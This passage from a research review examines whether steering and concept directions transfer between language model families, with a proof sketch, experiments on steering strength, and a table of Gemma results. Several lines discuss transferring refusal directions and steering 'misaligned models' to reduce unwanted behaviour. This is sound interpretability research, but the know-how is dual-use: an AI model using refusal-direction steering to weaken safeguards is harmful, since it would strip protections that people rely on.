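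*Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) sorts each model's token activations into clusters of any shape instead of looking for directions. It then compares two models by checking whether the same pairs of tokens cluster together in both. Agreement was strong between Qwen3 models of different sizes but weak across model families. Linear CKA scores were near their maximum between many layers of one model and missed differences that the clusters showed.

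This weak agreement could mean that model families organise concepts less similarly than the successful rotation maps suggest. But the clustering excluded more than half of the tokens at a typical layer as noise. A concept such as sentiment can also transfer without every cluster matching, so some directions may transfer well even when overall agreement is weak.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) starts from the observation that, even within one model, the same vector can work on one prompt and fail on another. Gao proposes that the result depends on a central axis and also on a plane perpendicular to it, where only some sectors are sensitive to steering. A failed transfer on a few prompts may therefore reflect the choice of prompts.

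### When equal outputs imply matching representations

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2021) proves that, under strict conditions, the representations of two models with the same outputs must be related by a linear map. For language models, let h(x) be the final activation for text x after the last normalisation, and let u_t be the row of the final matrix for token t. The probability of t is proportional to exp(u_t · h(x)). Suppose models A and B have the same width d and vocabulary, and give every token the same probability after every text.

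1. Choose one token as a reference and call it 0. In each model, log [p(t | x) / p(0 | x)] = (u_t − u₀) · h(x), because the normalising constant cancels.
2. Choose d other tokens and stack their differences u_t − u₀ as the rows of a matrix, D_A in one model and D_B in the other. Equal probabilities imply D_A h_A(x) = D_B h_B(x).
3. If the tokens are varied enough for D_B to be invertible, then h_B(x) = D_B⁻¹ D_A h_A(x).

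The matrix M = D_B⁻¹ D_A is the same for every text, so a concept direction v in model A corresponds to Mv in model B. If the final activations also vary in all d dimensions, M is invertible. M may not be a rotation, so the angles between concept directions can differ even when the models' outputs are identical.

Models from different families violate almost every condition, because their tokenisers, widths and probabilities differ. The theorem also covers only the final activation, whereas most steering takes place in the middle of the network. Two models can reach the same final activation by different steps. Distillation comes closest to meeting the conditions, because it trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities.

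Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have nearly equal outputs, with a very small Kullback–Leibler divergence (the measure K used earlier for side effects), and still have dissimilar representations. This could happen with rare tokens. If a token's probability is one in a million in model A and one in a billion in model B, it adds less than 0.00001 to the divergence. But the logarithm in step 1 differs by ln 1,000, or about 6.9, and the models' vectors have to account for that difference. So theory makes a linear match between similar models plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

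### One direction, four behaviours

All these comparisons use the cosine, which ignores a vector's length. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, shows that the length can determine what a vector does. He used gradient descent to train a single vector that steered a language model towards only one task at each of four strengths, and a different one each time. One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment.

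In another experiment, he trained two vectors that each steered the model toward a different task, but their sum steered it toward an unrelated third task. This contradicts the idea that adding two directions combines their concepts.

Nonlinear layers make such behaviour possible. Let a be the activation's component along the vector, and let r(x) be x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The combination

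r(a − 1) − 2r(a − 2) + r(a − 3)

is positive only when a lies between 1 and 3. A similar combination could respond only between 4 and 6. If these drive different behaviours, a strength of 2 produces one and a strength of 5 produces the other, although the cosine between the two steering vectors is exactly 1.

One could object that a difference of means is more natural than an optimised vector, because an optimiser can find odd vectors that never occur in normal use. Hewitt replies that averages in high-dimensional spaces are also strange and that optimised vectors steer better. He asks anyone who relies on naturalness to define it formally. His experiments prove that the vectors he describes exist but not that they are common, and he accepts that some directions may work linearly. No one has shown that an ordinary sentiment or refusal direction switches tasks as its strength changes.

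Even with a perfect map between models, a cosine of 1 therefore doesn't guarantee equal behaviour. Steering tests should cover a range of strengths and score behaviours other than the target, since a mapped vector of the wrong length could have effects that a narrower test would miss.

### Is Gemma different, or is the measure?

Several studies include Gemma and reach different results, so comparing them can partly test whether a mismatch comes from the model or from the method of comparison.

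| Study | Test | Result for Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Han | Anchor cosines | Outlier |
| Kim and Han | Probes for each concept | Weaker than the others, but above chance on average |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Mapped probes | Ordinary with the correct rule, failure with the rule for steering vectors |
| Wolfram and Schein | Nearest neighbours among texts | Ordinary |
| *Ventriloquist LLMs* | Linear map between final layers | Failure with every other family |
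| Xing and colleagues | Steering with other models' emotion vectors | Success in two sizes |
| *Actionable Activation Directions* | Steering between misaligned models | Works as source, fails as target |

Gemma models also resemble one another, as models in other families do. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compared the cosines among 20,000 tokens in models of different sizes and found that tokens usually have similar relative orientations within the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. In *Plato's Key*, facts transferred between Gemma models at least as well as between most other pairs. Both results make it unlikely that Gemma's representations are simply disordered, though neither covers the differences between Gemma and other families.

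Kim and Han's probe results suggest that part of the mismatch is a shift in the position of Gemma's texts. When the task was to pick one concept out of ten, the probes correctly classified 87% of Gemma's refusal texts and 56% of its scientific reasoning texts, but almost none for the other eight concepts. This would happen if nearly all of Gemma's texts landed in the region where the other models' texts for those two concepts lie. Such a shift wouldn't affect the order of positive and negative texts within a concept, and that order was largely preserved for mathematics (an AUROC of 0.97) and toxicity (0.93). But it was close to chance for scientific reasoning (0.56), emotion (0.59) and sentiment (0.61), so a shift can't be the whole explanation.

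An uneven stretch could account for much of the rest, as suggested earlier for Sadeghi and Becker's failures with probes mapped into Gemma. It would distort anchor cosines, but moderate stretching affects nearest neighbours less, and an affine map can correct for it. The stretch would be a real property of Gemma, but it wouldn't mean that Gemma lacks the concepts.

The steering results are harder to reconcile. In *Actionable Activation Directions*, vectors from Gemma reduced the unwanted behaviour from 70 to 27 cases out of 115 in Qwen and from 79 to 56 in Llama, and they also worked in Ministral. Vectors from all three failed in Gemma. One possible reason is that the vectors were too weak for Gemma's large activations. Xing and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling their vectors to the model. In Sudakov and colleagues' refusal tests, transfer between Gemma-2-2B and models from the Llama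 and Qwen families was also possible, though its success varied widely depending on the other model.

The studies used different Gemma versions, concepts and layers, so comparing them can't settle the question. For a cleaner test, one could take Kim and Han's five models and remove the few directions along which each model's anchor activations vary most, from both the anchors and the concept directions, then recompute the cosines. If Gemma's average rose towards those of the other models, the mismatch would lie mainly in those few directions. If it stayed low, and a centred rotation fitted on several thousand varied prompts also gave low cosines, Gemma probably arranges these concepts differently.
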